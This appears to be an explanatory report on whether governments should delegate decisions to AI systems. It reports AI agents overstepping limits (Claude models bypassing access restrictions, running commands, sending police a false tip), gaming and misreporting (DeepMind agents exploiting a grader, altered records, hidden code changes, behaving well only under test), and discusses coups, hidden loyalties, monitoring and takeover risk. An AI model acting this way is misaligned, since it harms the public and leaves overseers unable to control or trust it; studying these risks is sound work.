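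Now suppose the residents let a far more capable system plan the town's development for thirty years, with a vote every five years. By the first vote, few of the results are visible, and most of the evidence comes from the system itself. Rost warns that such a system could anticipate and shape the measures by which people judge it. Residents could keep voting on schedule with no independent reason to vote yes or no. Rost calls democratic authorisation "nominal" when citizens can no longer meaningfully contest what they have authorised. Raz's account of authority has the same problem.

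Voters often judge human governments badly too. Few can tell whether a finance minister caused a boom or was lucky. If authorisation required every voter to know this, no elected government would have it. But voters can rely on opposition parties, journalists and rival economists, who have reasons to expose a minister's failures and can often understand what she did. In the same way, a vote can authorise an AI system even if most voters can't judge its work, as long as some independent people can. If nobody can, more voters or more frequent votes won't help.

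A vote to hand over power permanently would be much harder to defend, even if the system were excellent. Christiano argues that a democratic decision loses its authority when it clearly violates the equality that democracy depends on. A permanent handover would take away the political say of people who voted against it, children too young to vote, and supporters who later changed their minds. The town can give the flood system a five-year mandate without taking away their say, provided the town keeps its own river gauges and someone who can read them.

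## The case that the transfer is dangerous even if each decision improves

The flood system works well, and over the next ten years the council also hands benefit claims, tax audits, building permits and the drafting of bylaws to AI systems. It tests each system fairly before the handover, and each one makes better decisions than the staff. Some critics accept all of this and still expect the town to end up worse off.

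Testing each handover to AI separately misses a risk that grows with the number of earlier handovers. If a council's AI system for processing benefits fails in the first year, the council can borrow clerks from the tax office. By the tenth year, every office has replaced its clerks with AI for equally good reasons, so there are none to borrow. The last handover can therefore be far more dangerous than the first, even if the two systems are equally good.

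### When a government stops needing its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this worry to whole societies. They think states serve their citizens partly because of elections, but that the state's less visible dependence on its citizens may matter more. Citizens pay the taxes, staff the offices, fill the army and mostly obey the law without constant policing. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator needs guards who will turn up for work.

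AI weakens each of these needs. If AI systems do most of the work in an economy, most tax revenue comes from the profits they generate, and a government loses less money when its people are badly educated. If they also do most police and military work, protests put much less pressure on rulers, who also have less reason to fear that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections can continue, but the politicians who win may ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what existing law means.

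Each AI system can follow its instructions while the state as a whole drifts away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues grant that such a state might have less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services. The usual measures of good government could therefore look good while citizens lost their influence, and competition between states would push each of them to give AI systems more authority.

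A government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income, but people who once funded the state would then depend on it for money, which would give the state power over them.

Part of the historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. One exception is Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil and has stayed one. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work, partly because pensioners vote. Voting can evidently protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these states still need their other citizens.

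Only part of this argument concerns the use of AI in government. Even if a finance ministry used no AI, its revenue could still shift from taxes on wages to taxes on the profits of AI companies. A government does directly control how many of its own officials, police and soldiers it replaces with AI.

### A model of fading expertise

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to work out how fast a government could lose control. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting slow risks. Sahoo expects this habit to get worse with AI systems that amplify whatever attracts attention. Careful human discussion then looks too slow, so officials delegate more to the systems. As they do, they lose the skills they need to question the systems, which leads them to delegate even more.

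A formula describes the loss of skill from one year to the next:

Ability next year = ability this year × (1 − 0.08 × share delegated − 0.09)

Ability here means how well officials can question and change the AI systems' recommendations. The 0.09 applies only in years when they don't use that ability. Sahoo bases both rates on studies of outsourcing and of skills that fade without practice. An office that delegates everything and never questions the results loses 17% of its ability each year and has about 16% left after ten years.

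In the simulations, officials pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Slower or faster rates move that point to anywhere from 8 to 50 years, and Sahoo concludes that the rates affect only the timing. But the formula leaves out hiring and training, so ability can only stay level or fall. Sahoo therefore assumes rather than shows that an office that delegates anything will decline, whatever the rates.

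Sahoo offers a model of how a government could lose its expertise, but no evidence yet that AI is causing this anywhere. The paper's only data come from the US federal budget, where by Sahoo's count spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. AI played no part in that decline. The paper also states that prevention made up about 52% of federal spending in 2024, which is impossible because the whole budget was trillions of dollars.

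### Power for whoever controls the systems

A state can also stay strong while fewer people control it. In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to seize power. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of top AI projects are the most likely to try, and that such a coup could happen even in established democracies.

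People who abuse power have always needed helpers. Even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, as *AI-enabled coups* points out, and helpers can refuse. In 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of President Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters locked the list in his safe and, with the Treasury secretary's support, did not carry out the investigations.

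Suppose AI agents choose whom to audit more accurately and fairly than inspectors did. A president who wants to punish opponents no longer has to win over someone like Walters and hundreds of inspectors. One person who can change the agents' instructions may be enough, and the agents won't resign or call a newspaper. Ten years of excellent audits would not reveal this danger, because nobody would have ordered the agents to target opponents during that time.

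Hidden loyalties would be even harder to detect. A developer or an intruder could train a system to serve everyone properly until a particular person needs its help. Until then its decisions would be good, so it would pass every test of decision quality. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties. Such an audit would have to examine the system's training, because its past decisions would show no sign of the loyalty.

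They also worry that senior people in an AI project or a government could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion or cyberattacks, while everyone else has only weaker ones.

A supplier can gain power over a government without a coup. Once a country collects its taxes with one company's model, the company can raise the price, withdraw the model or change it overnight, and ministers will have that in mind when they write rules for the AI industry. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, but this only helps if one provider can replace another. The UAE's FedAI platform has seventeen technology partners, but if one supplies the models and another the servers, the government depends on both.

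Coup plotters who rely on AI also put themselves at risk. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* on the web forum LessWrong commented that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems, and couldn't easily use people to control those systems at the same time. It might then be very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves.

### Systems that go beyond their mandate

Misalignment can cause trouble in a government long before any system tries to take power. A system may ignore limits that get in the way of its task.

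In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic described cases in which its Claude models, during tests and internal use, had done this on real websites, including some run by federal, state or local agencies in the United States. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the models submitted sensitive forms when they should not have, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

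The AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip about someone it claimed to have seen in the area. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit sending forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them more than two months later.

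The false tip shows the weakness of a mandate that lists what an agent may not do, because nobody can think of everything to prohibit. A list of permitted actions would be safer, but a persistent model may work around a clear restriction too. For example, a benefits agent might be unable to open a claimant's tax file because the law keeps tax and benefit records apart. If the agent found another way to the file, its decision on the claim would probably be more accurate, so a test of decision quality alone would reward it for breaking the law.

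Anthropic described cases it had found without saying how often they happen, and no government had given these models any authority. The frequency seems to depend heavily on the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that one Claude model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a British government security test with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million other transcripts, most without signs of internet access, that found only four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems.

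Anthropic has published case studies of agents that altered records or hid a change to a program's code. Altered records would worry a government more than a stray form, because auditors rely on records to find other problems.

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems in mathematics. After they had solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The trick spread through a shared library of accepted proofs and later through messages between agents. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions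 not to.

A ministry that tests its agents one at a time could underestimate how often they will cheat once they work together. If managers judge agents by how many cases they close, one agent might close benefit claims without reading them, and hundreds of others could copy it. An experiment with mathematics problems doesn't show how often this would happen in a ministry, which could also limit what its agents see of each other's work. Officials also copy each other's shortcuts, so a fair comparison would need figures for them too.

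### Corrupt officials, law-following AI and rival systems

Defenders of delegation can reply that human government already has these problems. Companies capture regulators, officials sell contracts, and generals stage coups. The freedom that let Walters refuse an improper order also lets an inspector take a bribe or quietly block a policy that voters chose. Many officials have also carried out monstrous orders rather than refuse them.

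The reply is strong if only the average matters. Suppose bribes decide 5% of a country's tax audits every year. An AI system would decide every audit honestly, except that each year there is a 1% chance that someone secretly takes control of it and decides them all. On average, 1% of audits would be corrupt under the system, compared with 5% under the officials. But the country can live with the officials' steady corruption and fight it. With the system, there is about an 18% chance over twenty years that one person gets to use the tax office against every rival at once. If that happens before an election, that person may be able to stop anyone from taking the system back.

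AI systems might also be better than people at refusing unlawful orders. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that developers design AI agents for high-stakes settings such as government to be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. Such an agent would refuse to audit people for their politics, and so would every copy of it, whereas a president can replace a tax commissioner who refuses with one who is willing.

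But someone has to tell the agents what the law is when the president's lawyers and the courts disagree, and a leader with a large enough majority in parliament may be able to make an unlawful order legal. Anthropic's cases also suggest that current models don't keep to limits reliably enough for a country to rely on them to protect its constitution. Refusing orders can also conflict with Rost's requirement that people be able to correct a system. An agent could satisfy both by refusing unlawful orders but not resisting changes to its training. A leader who controls the training could then remove the refusal, so the protection depends on no one person having that control.

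Several competing AI systems could check each other. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes extending checks and balances to four groups: people, the state, companies, and AI systems powerful enough to count as a group of their own. This is an institutional design, and the paper doesn't test whether AI systems would act as checks in practice.

The DeepMind experiment offers some evidence. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24% of the agents tried to stop the cheating by checking the false proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they could not enforce anything.

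AI systems can act as watchdogs, but they need powers to be effective. An AI auditor in a ministry might need the power to freeze a payment until a person has checked it. It must also be independent of the systems it audits. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that misaligned behaviour may appear in many copies of a model at once, and that agents which are safe alone are often unsafe in groups. Anderson describes one incident in which OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. Buying the auditor and the tax agents from different suppliers would reduce this risk, though models with similar training may still make the same mistakes.

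### How to tell healthy delegation from a loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex laws have become, how much AI systems contribute to policy, law and security, and whether democratic procedures still affect results. Sahoo would also track how long policy experts stay in their jobs and how often people challenge AI recommendations. The table combines some of these signs with others that follow from the dangers of central control and dependence on a supplier.

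| What to observe | Healthy delegation | Loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | A new government changes a policy, and the systems' decisions change with it | Decisions stay much the same whoever wins |
| Challenges | People challenge wrong decisions and get them changed | Few people challenge even decisions that are plainly wrong |
| Staff | Experienced people stay and can run the service without AI for a week | Experienced people leave, and the service stops when the system does |
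| Laws | A lawyer can explain a new law without help from AI | People need an AI system to find out what the law requires |
| Instructions | Several people must approve a change, and outsiders can see it | One person can change them in secret |
| Suppliers | The government has moved a service from one supplier to another | Ministers accept terms they dislike because they can't leave |

Some of these signs are easy to misread. If officials challenge fewer decisions each year, the system may have improved or the officials may have stopped checking. An auditor could find out which by mixing some deliberately wrong decisions in with the real ones and counting how many the officials catch. Sahoo warns that a busy complaints office may make a government look accountable even when almost no complaint succeeds, so the number of decisions that complaints change matters more than the number of complaints.

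Elections are probably the most revealing sign of whether officials still hold power, because the other controls exist largely to make votes count. Suppose the town's voters replace a council that wanted to buy out the riverside houses with one that wants to rebuild them. The AI system's permit decisions along the river should change within months. If they don't, there may be an innocent reason, such as a national flood law. But if nobody at the town hall can find the reason without asking the system, the council has lost some of its power, even if every permit was sound.

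## How to test whether an AI system would decide better than officials

Before the town hands its permits or its evacuations to an AI system, it needs to know whether the system would really decide better than the staff. A test that could show this has five parts:

1. An agreed aim. The council says what the decisions are for and how much each kind of mistake matters, before anyone sees the results.
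2. The human baseline. Researchers measure how the present officials decide in practice, including the decisions they make late or forget to make.
3. A fair comparison. The officials and the system face the same kinds of cases, with the information and time they would really have.
4. The cost of rare disasters. The council weighs everyday gains against the chance of a catastrophe, even if none happens during the trial.
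5. Effects at scale. Researchers look for harms that appear only once the system handles almost every case.

Evaluators have to set the aim before the test because the same result can count as a success under one aim and a failure under another. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes a risk score that Virginia introduced for sentencing in 2003. A simulation by Stevenson and Doleac suggested that if judges had always followed the score, fewer people would have gone to prison and slightly more would have reoffended. That would have been an improvement by the legislature's main aim, which was to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, but a failure if the main aim had been to reduce crime.

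The result also depends on which officials the system is compared with, because some decide better than others. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 bail judges and found that some did better than the algorithm that advised them. A system that decides better than the average official may still decide worse than the best ones, and a council might gain as much from having its best officers train the others as from using the system.

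### Weighing accuracy against aims

A system can be more accurate than an official and still decide worse if it pursues different aims. Economists have a standard model for weighing accuracy against differences in aims, in which the agent knows more than the principal but is biased. The textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) applies this model to a legislature and an agency.

Suppose a flood will reach either eight streets or twelve, with equal chances, and the duty officer can't tell which. She evacuates ten, so she is wrong by two either way. In the model, loss is the squared error, so hers is 4. This equals the variance of the number of streets flooded, which is the average squared distance from its mean.

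The AI system reads the gauges upstream, so it knows roughly how far the water will come. It still errs by one street in either direction, which gives it an error variance of 1. It also has a bias. Its makers trained it partly to save on evacuation costs, so on top of any error it clears 1.5 streets too few. Its loss is:

Bias² + error variance = 1.5² + 1 = 3.25

This is less than 4, so the council should delegate, even though the system is somewhat misaligned.

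But the council may be unsure of the bias. If there is a 10% chance that the bias is really six streets, the loss in that case is 6² + 1 = 37, and the expected loss becomes:

0.9 × 3.25 + 0.1 × 37 = 6.625

Now the officer should keep the job. The council should switch to the system only if the chance that it has the larger bias is below 0.75 ÷ 33.75, or about 2.2%. Better forecasts would not change this conclusion, because nearly all of the expected loss comes from the system's aims. Even if engineers removed every random error, the expected loss would still be 5.625.

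The result depends heavily on squaring the errors, which makes one miss of six streets count as much as 36 misses of one street. If every street counted equally, the system's expected loss would be 1.95 and the officer's 2, so delegation would be only slightly better. Squaring also counts an unnecessary evacuation the same as a missed one, which few residents would accept. The council therefore has to decide how much worse a large mistake is than a small one before using the model.

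An auditor who checks only whether a town evacuates the right number of streets on average can also miss a bias. If an AI system clears six streets too many in half of all floods and six too few in the rest, its average bias is zero, but it is wrong by six streets in every flood. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) therefore averages the squared bias in its model of when people should delegate to AI, so opposite errors don't cancel.

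### Limits on what the system may choose

The council could still delegate but limit the system's choices. Laussel and Long (2019) found that voters who don't fully know a politician's preferences should set a floor and a cap on policy and let the politician choose in between. The range should be wider when voters are less sure about the state of the world, and narrower when they are less sure about the politician's bias.

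In the flood example, the council could require the system to evacuate at least eight streets and at most twelve. Even with the large bias, the system would then miss at most four streets that needed evacuating. The expected loss falls from 6.625 to about 2.3, which makes delegation the better choice again. But a real flood could exceed that range. If a dam failed and the water reached thirty streets, the cap would leave at least eighteen of them unevacuated.

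The size of the bias matters even more to a council that plans for the worst. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) considers a principal who doesn't know how likely different situations are and judges each rule by its worst case. When the size of the bias is also unknown, *Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds that the principal should use the rule designed for the largest possible bias. The town would then plan for six streets even if the chance of that is tiny. This is sensible if nobody can estimate the chance, but it gives up a lot if good evidence puts it at one in a million.

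*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of aims is extreme. Someone who knows less than the agent may also block good decisions. But *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) points out that models of this kind assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. A council that cannot rule out a bias of six streets has a better reason to keep a veto than Dessein's principal usually does.

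Herrmann and colleagues also prove that letting an agent decide every kind of problem requires near-perfect alignment. But a system with quite different values can still be worth using for a narrow set of problems if it is accurate enough.

### How a misaligned system could pass

Checking a system against known facts may not reveal its aims. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that knows a risky treatment helps 40% of patients, but not which ones. The hospital gives an AI system an extra fact about each patient, which splits them into groups of 40% and 60%. Unknown to the hospital, the treatment helps exactly the patients in the smaller group.

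A misaligned system could report that two-thirds of the larger group need the treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the hospital's records exactly. The hospital would then treat everyone in the larger group, and none of them would benefit. If each correct treatment adds one point and each wrong one subtracts one, the hospital would score 40 points per hundred patients with an honest system, minus 60 with this one, and zero without AI, because it would treat nobody.

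This is a deliberately extreme case, and the hospital might discover the problem by following up its first few patients. Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many people the system can affect. If a quarter of patients need treatment and the system receives only a fact that singles out 1% of them, it can cause wrong treatment for at most 1%. The limit also restricts how much good the system can do.

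### Outcomes that nobody sees

Many government decisions make it impossible to observe the outcome that would show whether they were right. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that it is common wherever officials screen people. It would therefore also affect decisions about visas and business licences.

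In a hypothetical example, a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them fail to return to court. An algorithm would also release 70, but it would jail ten people she released and release ten she jailed. Court records show that six of the ten it would have jailed failed to return, so it would have prevented those six failures. Nobody knows whether the ten it would have released would have returned, because the judge jailed them. The algorithm's total could therefore be anywhere from 8 failures, if all ten had returned, to 18, if none had, compared with the judge's 14.

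Researchers could assume that those ten would have behaved like released defendants with the same age and criminal record. But the judge may have jailed them because of something she noticed in court that isn't in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when officials have information that isn't in the data, researchers may be able to find only a range of possible answers.

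The best-known attempt to get around this is a 2018 study of American bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, it worked as follows:

1. The researchers chose bail because the law told these judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee or be arrested again. In sentencing, a judge may also want to punish or deter, which makes her decisions harder to compare with a prediction.
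2. They trained a program on past cases to predict that risk.
3. They used the random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges released some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, and so revealed how such people behaved.
4. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions about what the judges might have seen.

In these simulations, the program could have reduced crime, which here mostly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime. It could have done this while also reducing racial disparities.

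The judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They often released high-risk people facing minor charges and treated low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous. Even a program trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges, which suggests that part of the gain came from consistency.

Later work makes the case for replacing judges look weaker. Rambachan (2024) used the same data but assumed less about what judges care about, and found that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing their decisions where those mistakes occurred improved the results. Whether replacing every decision would help depended on how one weighs the harm of jailing defendants against the harm of their misconduct.

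### What happened in a real court

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested a simpler tool, the Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on a defendant's age and criminal history. For each hearing, they randomised whether the judge saw the tool's assessment. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the trial as the first real-world one to randomise judges' access to algorithmic risk scores.

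*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation 70% of the time when the judge did not see it and 75% of the time when the judge did. The rate of mistaken decisions did not change.

Random assignment let them measure this despite the missing outcomes. Suppose each group contains the same unknown number of people, N, who would behave well without cash bail. If the judge lets 600 of them go without cash bail in one group and 620 in the other, she wrongly demands it from N − 600 and N − 620 people, a difference of 20 whatever N is. The researchers could then add the mistakes they could see, such as released people who didn't return.

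The tool was harder to evaluate by itself, because it never decided bail alone for any group of defendants. The researchers could still calculate a range for its performance, and it did worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. Following its recommendations would have meant requiring cash bail from more people who didn't need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but that analysis is from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

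The trial is a reason not to assume that a court would get the gains found in simulations. It does not refute Kleinberg and colleagues, because their program was much more sophisticated than this formula. Other field studies are less reliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in jailing and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

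### Usable trial designs

A government can choose among several designs, depending on how quickly outcomes appear and how much harm a mistake could do.

| Design | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Officials make the real decisions while the system records what it would have done | Outcomes of the decisions that officials didn't make |
| Random assignment | Chance decides whether the system or an official handles each case | Harms that appear only when the system handles nearly every case |
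| Staged rollout | Offices adopt the system in an order drawn by lot, and researchers compare early offices with late ones | Small effects, because there are few offices |
| Recorded forecasts | Officials and the system write down what they expect from each option before anyone decides | The accuracy of forecasts about options that nobody chose |

Shadow running suits the flood system because whether the river floods shows who was right, and nobody depends on the system during the test. For permits, the council could also choose at random whose decision takes effect, but only for applications on which the system and the staff disagree, since cases where they agree reveal little about which is better. If the law requires a person to decide, the council can still randomize whether that person sees the system's advice, as happened in Wisconsin.

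A misaligned system might behave well only while people are testing it. Fudenberg and Liang describe a proposal by Chen and colleagues to mix tests with real tasks without revealing which is which. A misaligned system then has to behave well all the time or risk being caught. This works only if there are enough tests and the system can't tell them apart from real work.

A staged rollout is often the most practical choice, because a large government can't convert every office at once. The UAE, which wants half of its federal government to run on AI agents by 2028, could draw lots to decide which offices go first. If it starts with the most eager or best-run offices, it won't know whether a later difference in results came from the agents or the staff.

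Recorded forecasts help when outcomes take longer to appear. Before the council chooses between rebuilding the riverside houses and buying them out, its planners and the system could each estimate the cost of both plans and the chance of another flood within ten years. An outsider would keep the estimates so nobody could revise them. Researchers could later score the forecasts, but only for the plan the council chose.

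### Disasters and effects that trials miss

An ordinary trial is too short to measure rare disasters. Suppose the flood system saves two more lives a year than the officers would, but each year it has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a way that kills 2,000 people. On average, these failures would kill four people a year, so the town would be better off with its officers. Yet a five-year trial would have a 99% chance of ending without such a failure, making the system look better than the officers.

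Testing the system on more ordinary floods is a slow way to learn how likely a disaster is. Three hundred floods in a row without one would show only that the risk is probably below about 1% per flood. Engineers can learn more by replaying past dam failures, disconnecting some of the gauges, or trying to break into the software. They should put the officers through the same drills.

Other problems appear only when the system is in wide use. Architects have little reason to study a system that decides 200 permits in a trial, but once it decides every permit, some will learn which wording gets approved. Flood systems in ten towns could each give a sensible evacuation order and together send everyone onto the same motorway.

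Herrmann and colleagues make a related point about reach, their term for the range of actions open to an agent. A more capable system may face different problems from those officials face, such as high-stakes negotiations with other automated systems. If so, its record on the officials' old cases would be a poor guide to how well it would decide new ones. A staged rollout by region could reveal some of these effects, while random assignment within one office would probably hide them.

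### Why national strategy resists testing

Governments make some strategic decisions too rarely to test whether an AI system would make them better. A government may choose between roads and railways as the basis of its transport policy only once in a generation. Suppose that whenever an AI system and the ministers disagree about strategy, the system is right 70% of the time. Researchers would need about 50 disagreements to have a good chance of telling this apart from luck. At one disagreement a year, that would take 50 years, during which the ministers and the system would both change many times.

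Researchers would have to know whether the AI system or the officials made the better decision. If the government builds railways, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had built roads. Researchers also cannot randomly assign the other plan to a second country with the same people and economy, because no such country exists.

People also disagree about the aims. One party may judge the railways by economic growth and another by clean air or by how well they serve remote villages. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to review risk assessment partly because a missed court date is a fairly clear outcome, while the correctness of a legal opinion is much harder to measure. The success of a grand strategy is even harder to measure.

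Officials can test some parts of a strategy within a few years, for example by comparing a railway's forecast construction costs with the bills and its forecast passenger numbers with ticket sales. If an AI system's forecasts are consistently better than the ministry's, that is a good reason to ask for the system's advice about the next railway, but only weak evidence that it should decide how much clean air is worth.

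In diplomacy and defence, opponents also adapt. A rival government that learns how an AI negotiator responds to threats will make more of the threats that work, so a system that has done well can start to do worse. Shadow running can't reveal this, because the rival is responding to the diplomats, not the system. War games against skilled people trying to exploit the system would be a better test, but a real rival may have more time, better intelligence and an AI system of its own.

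## How well AI systems judge matters of state

Researchers have tested AI systems on several skills that governing requires, such as predicting events, responding to threats and dividing money among competing needs. They have rarely compared AI systems with officials on the same government decision. Several of the studies also used models that were a generation or two old by December 2026, so newer models may no longer have the weaknesses the researchers found.

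### Forecasting events

Many government decisions are partly bets on what will happen next. A town that evacuates 3,000 people is betting that the river will flood.

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability she gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a river an 80% chance of flooding before March. If it floods, her score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, her score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25 each time. Over many questions, a forecaster does best by stating the probability she believes.

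In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Half the questions in ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing contest, come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and many concern one-off events.

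Cassi AI built the top system, which breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the measured one about 41% of the time. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before. This happened sooner than most people expected. In a survey published that February, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert thought it would do so by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

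The Forecasting Research Institute gave two caveats about its results. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the superforecasters and the newer AI systems answered different questions, and the statistical adjustment that makes their scores comparable grows less reliable each year. The margins of error also overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. Until it scores them, the claim of parity depends on the predictions from 2024.

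Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its criticisms are good. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. It also objects that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are very different from the problems that governments bring to forecasters.

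The most serious criticism of ForecastBench is that entrants can copy the market's forecast. For each market question, it shows them a recent market price, which is already a good forecast. One older model, GPT-4.5, gave answers that correlated 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, therefore compared every entrant with the market. Of 527 entrants, 442 forecast significantly worse than the market, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for multiple tests. The two that came closest were Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices.

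Copying market prices matters to a government because most of its decisions have no price to copy. Nobody runs a prediction market on whether infections will rise in one region if its schools stay open. Dominus reports that the institute's own test models scored 51.5 without market prices and 68.1 with them, on an index where answering 50% to every question scores 50. Repeating the prices they saw would have scored 70.9. These models had fewer tools than the leading entrants, so a good system would probably score above 51.5 without prices, but the July ranking doesn't show how far above.

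A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids some of these problems, because people and AI systems answered the same questions at the same time. Between January and April 2026, Metaculus had ten professional forecasters answer 99 questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with those of ten leading AI systems, which it had picked by their results on other questions.

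The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points per question, which is too little to rule out luck. A lead of that size is equivalent to the professionals giving an 80% chance to an event that happened, when the bots gave it 79%. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points, which is equivalent to 80% against 65%. They were still ahead on 64% of the questions in 2026, but Metaculus notes that the bots often had larger margins on the questions they won. Nine of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

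Good Judgment wrote in July that these professionals had led in every round "by a large margin", but that was no longer true. Most of the leading bots whose makers answered a survey used GPT-5.4, and newer models might have won.

An AI system can be good enough for delegation without matching superforecasters. For a flood decision, the relevant comparison is with the duty officer, and very few duty officers are superforecasters. If a system does match the world's best forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months, it probably beats most ministries on similar questions. But a government could get much of the same improvement by hiring superforecasters instead.

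### Why a good forecast can be bad advice

The Financial Times compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices, while the superforecasters did better. Before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters kept their estimate of the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's fell below 90% for a time.

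But even a perfect score on this test would show only that a forecaster can predict what central bankers will do, not that it knows what they should do. To set interest rates, a system would need to know how inflation and employment would respond to each possible rate.

A system can predict events well and still be wrong about what a policy does. Suppose 100 towns on low ground have built flood walls, and 30 of them flood within ten years. Without the walls, 60 would have flooded. Another 100 towns on high ground have no walls, and 10 of them flood. A system that learns only from these records will correctly predict a 30% chance of flooding for walled towns and 10% for the others. If a council asks whether to build a wall, the system may advise against it because walls seem to triple the risk, when they actually halved it in the towns that built them.

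Language models are trained on plenty of engineering texts, so a current one would probably not make such a crude mistake about flood walls. It might still make a similar mistake about housing benefits or police patrols, where people know less about causes. Forecasting tournaments do little to reveal such mistakes, because they can only score forecasts about the option a government chose.

The tournaments also favour short-term questions. Metaculus asked questions that would be settled between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. It may take decades to learn whether buying out the riverside houses saves the town money.

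### Simulated nuclear crises

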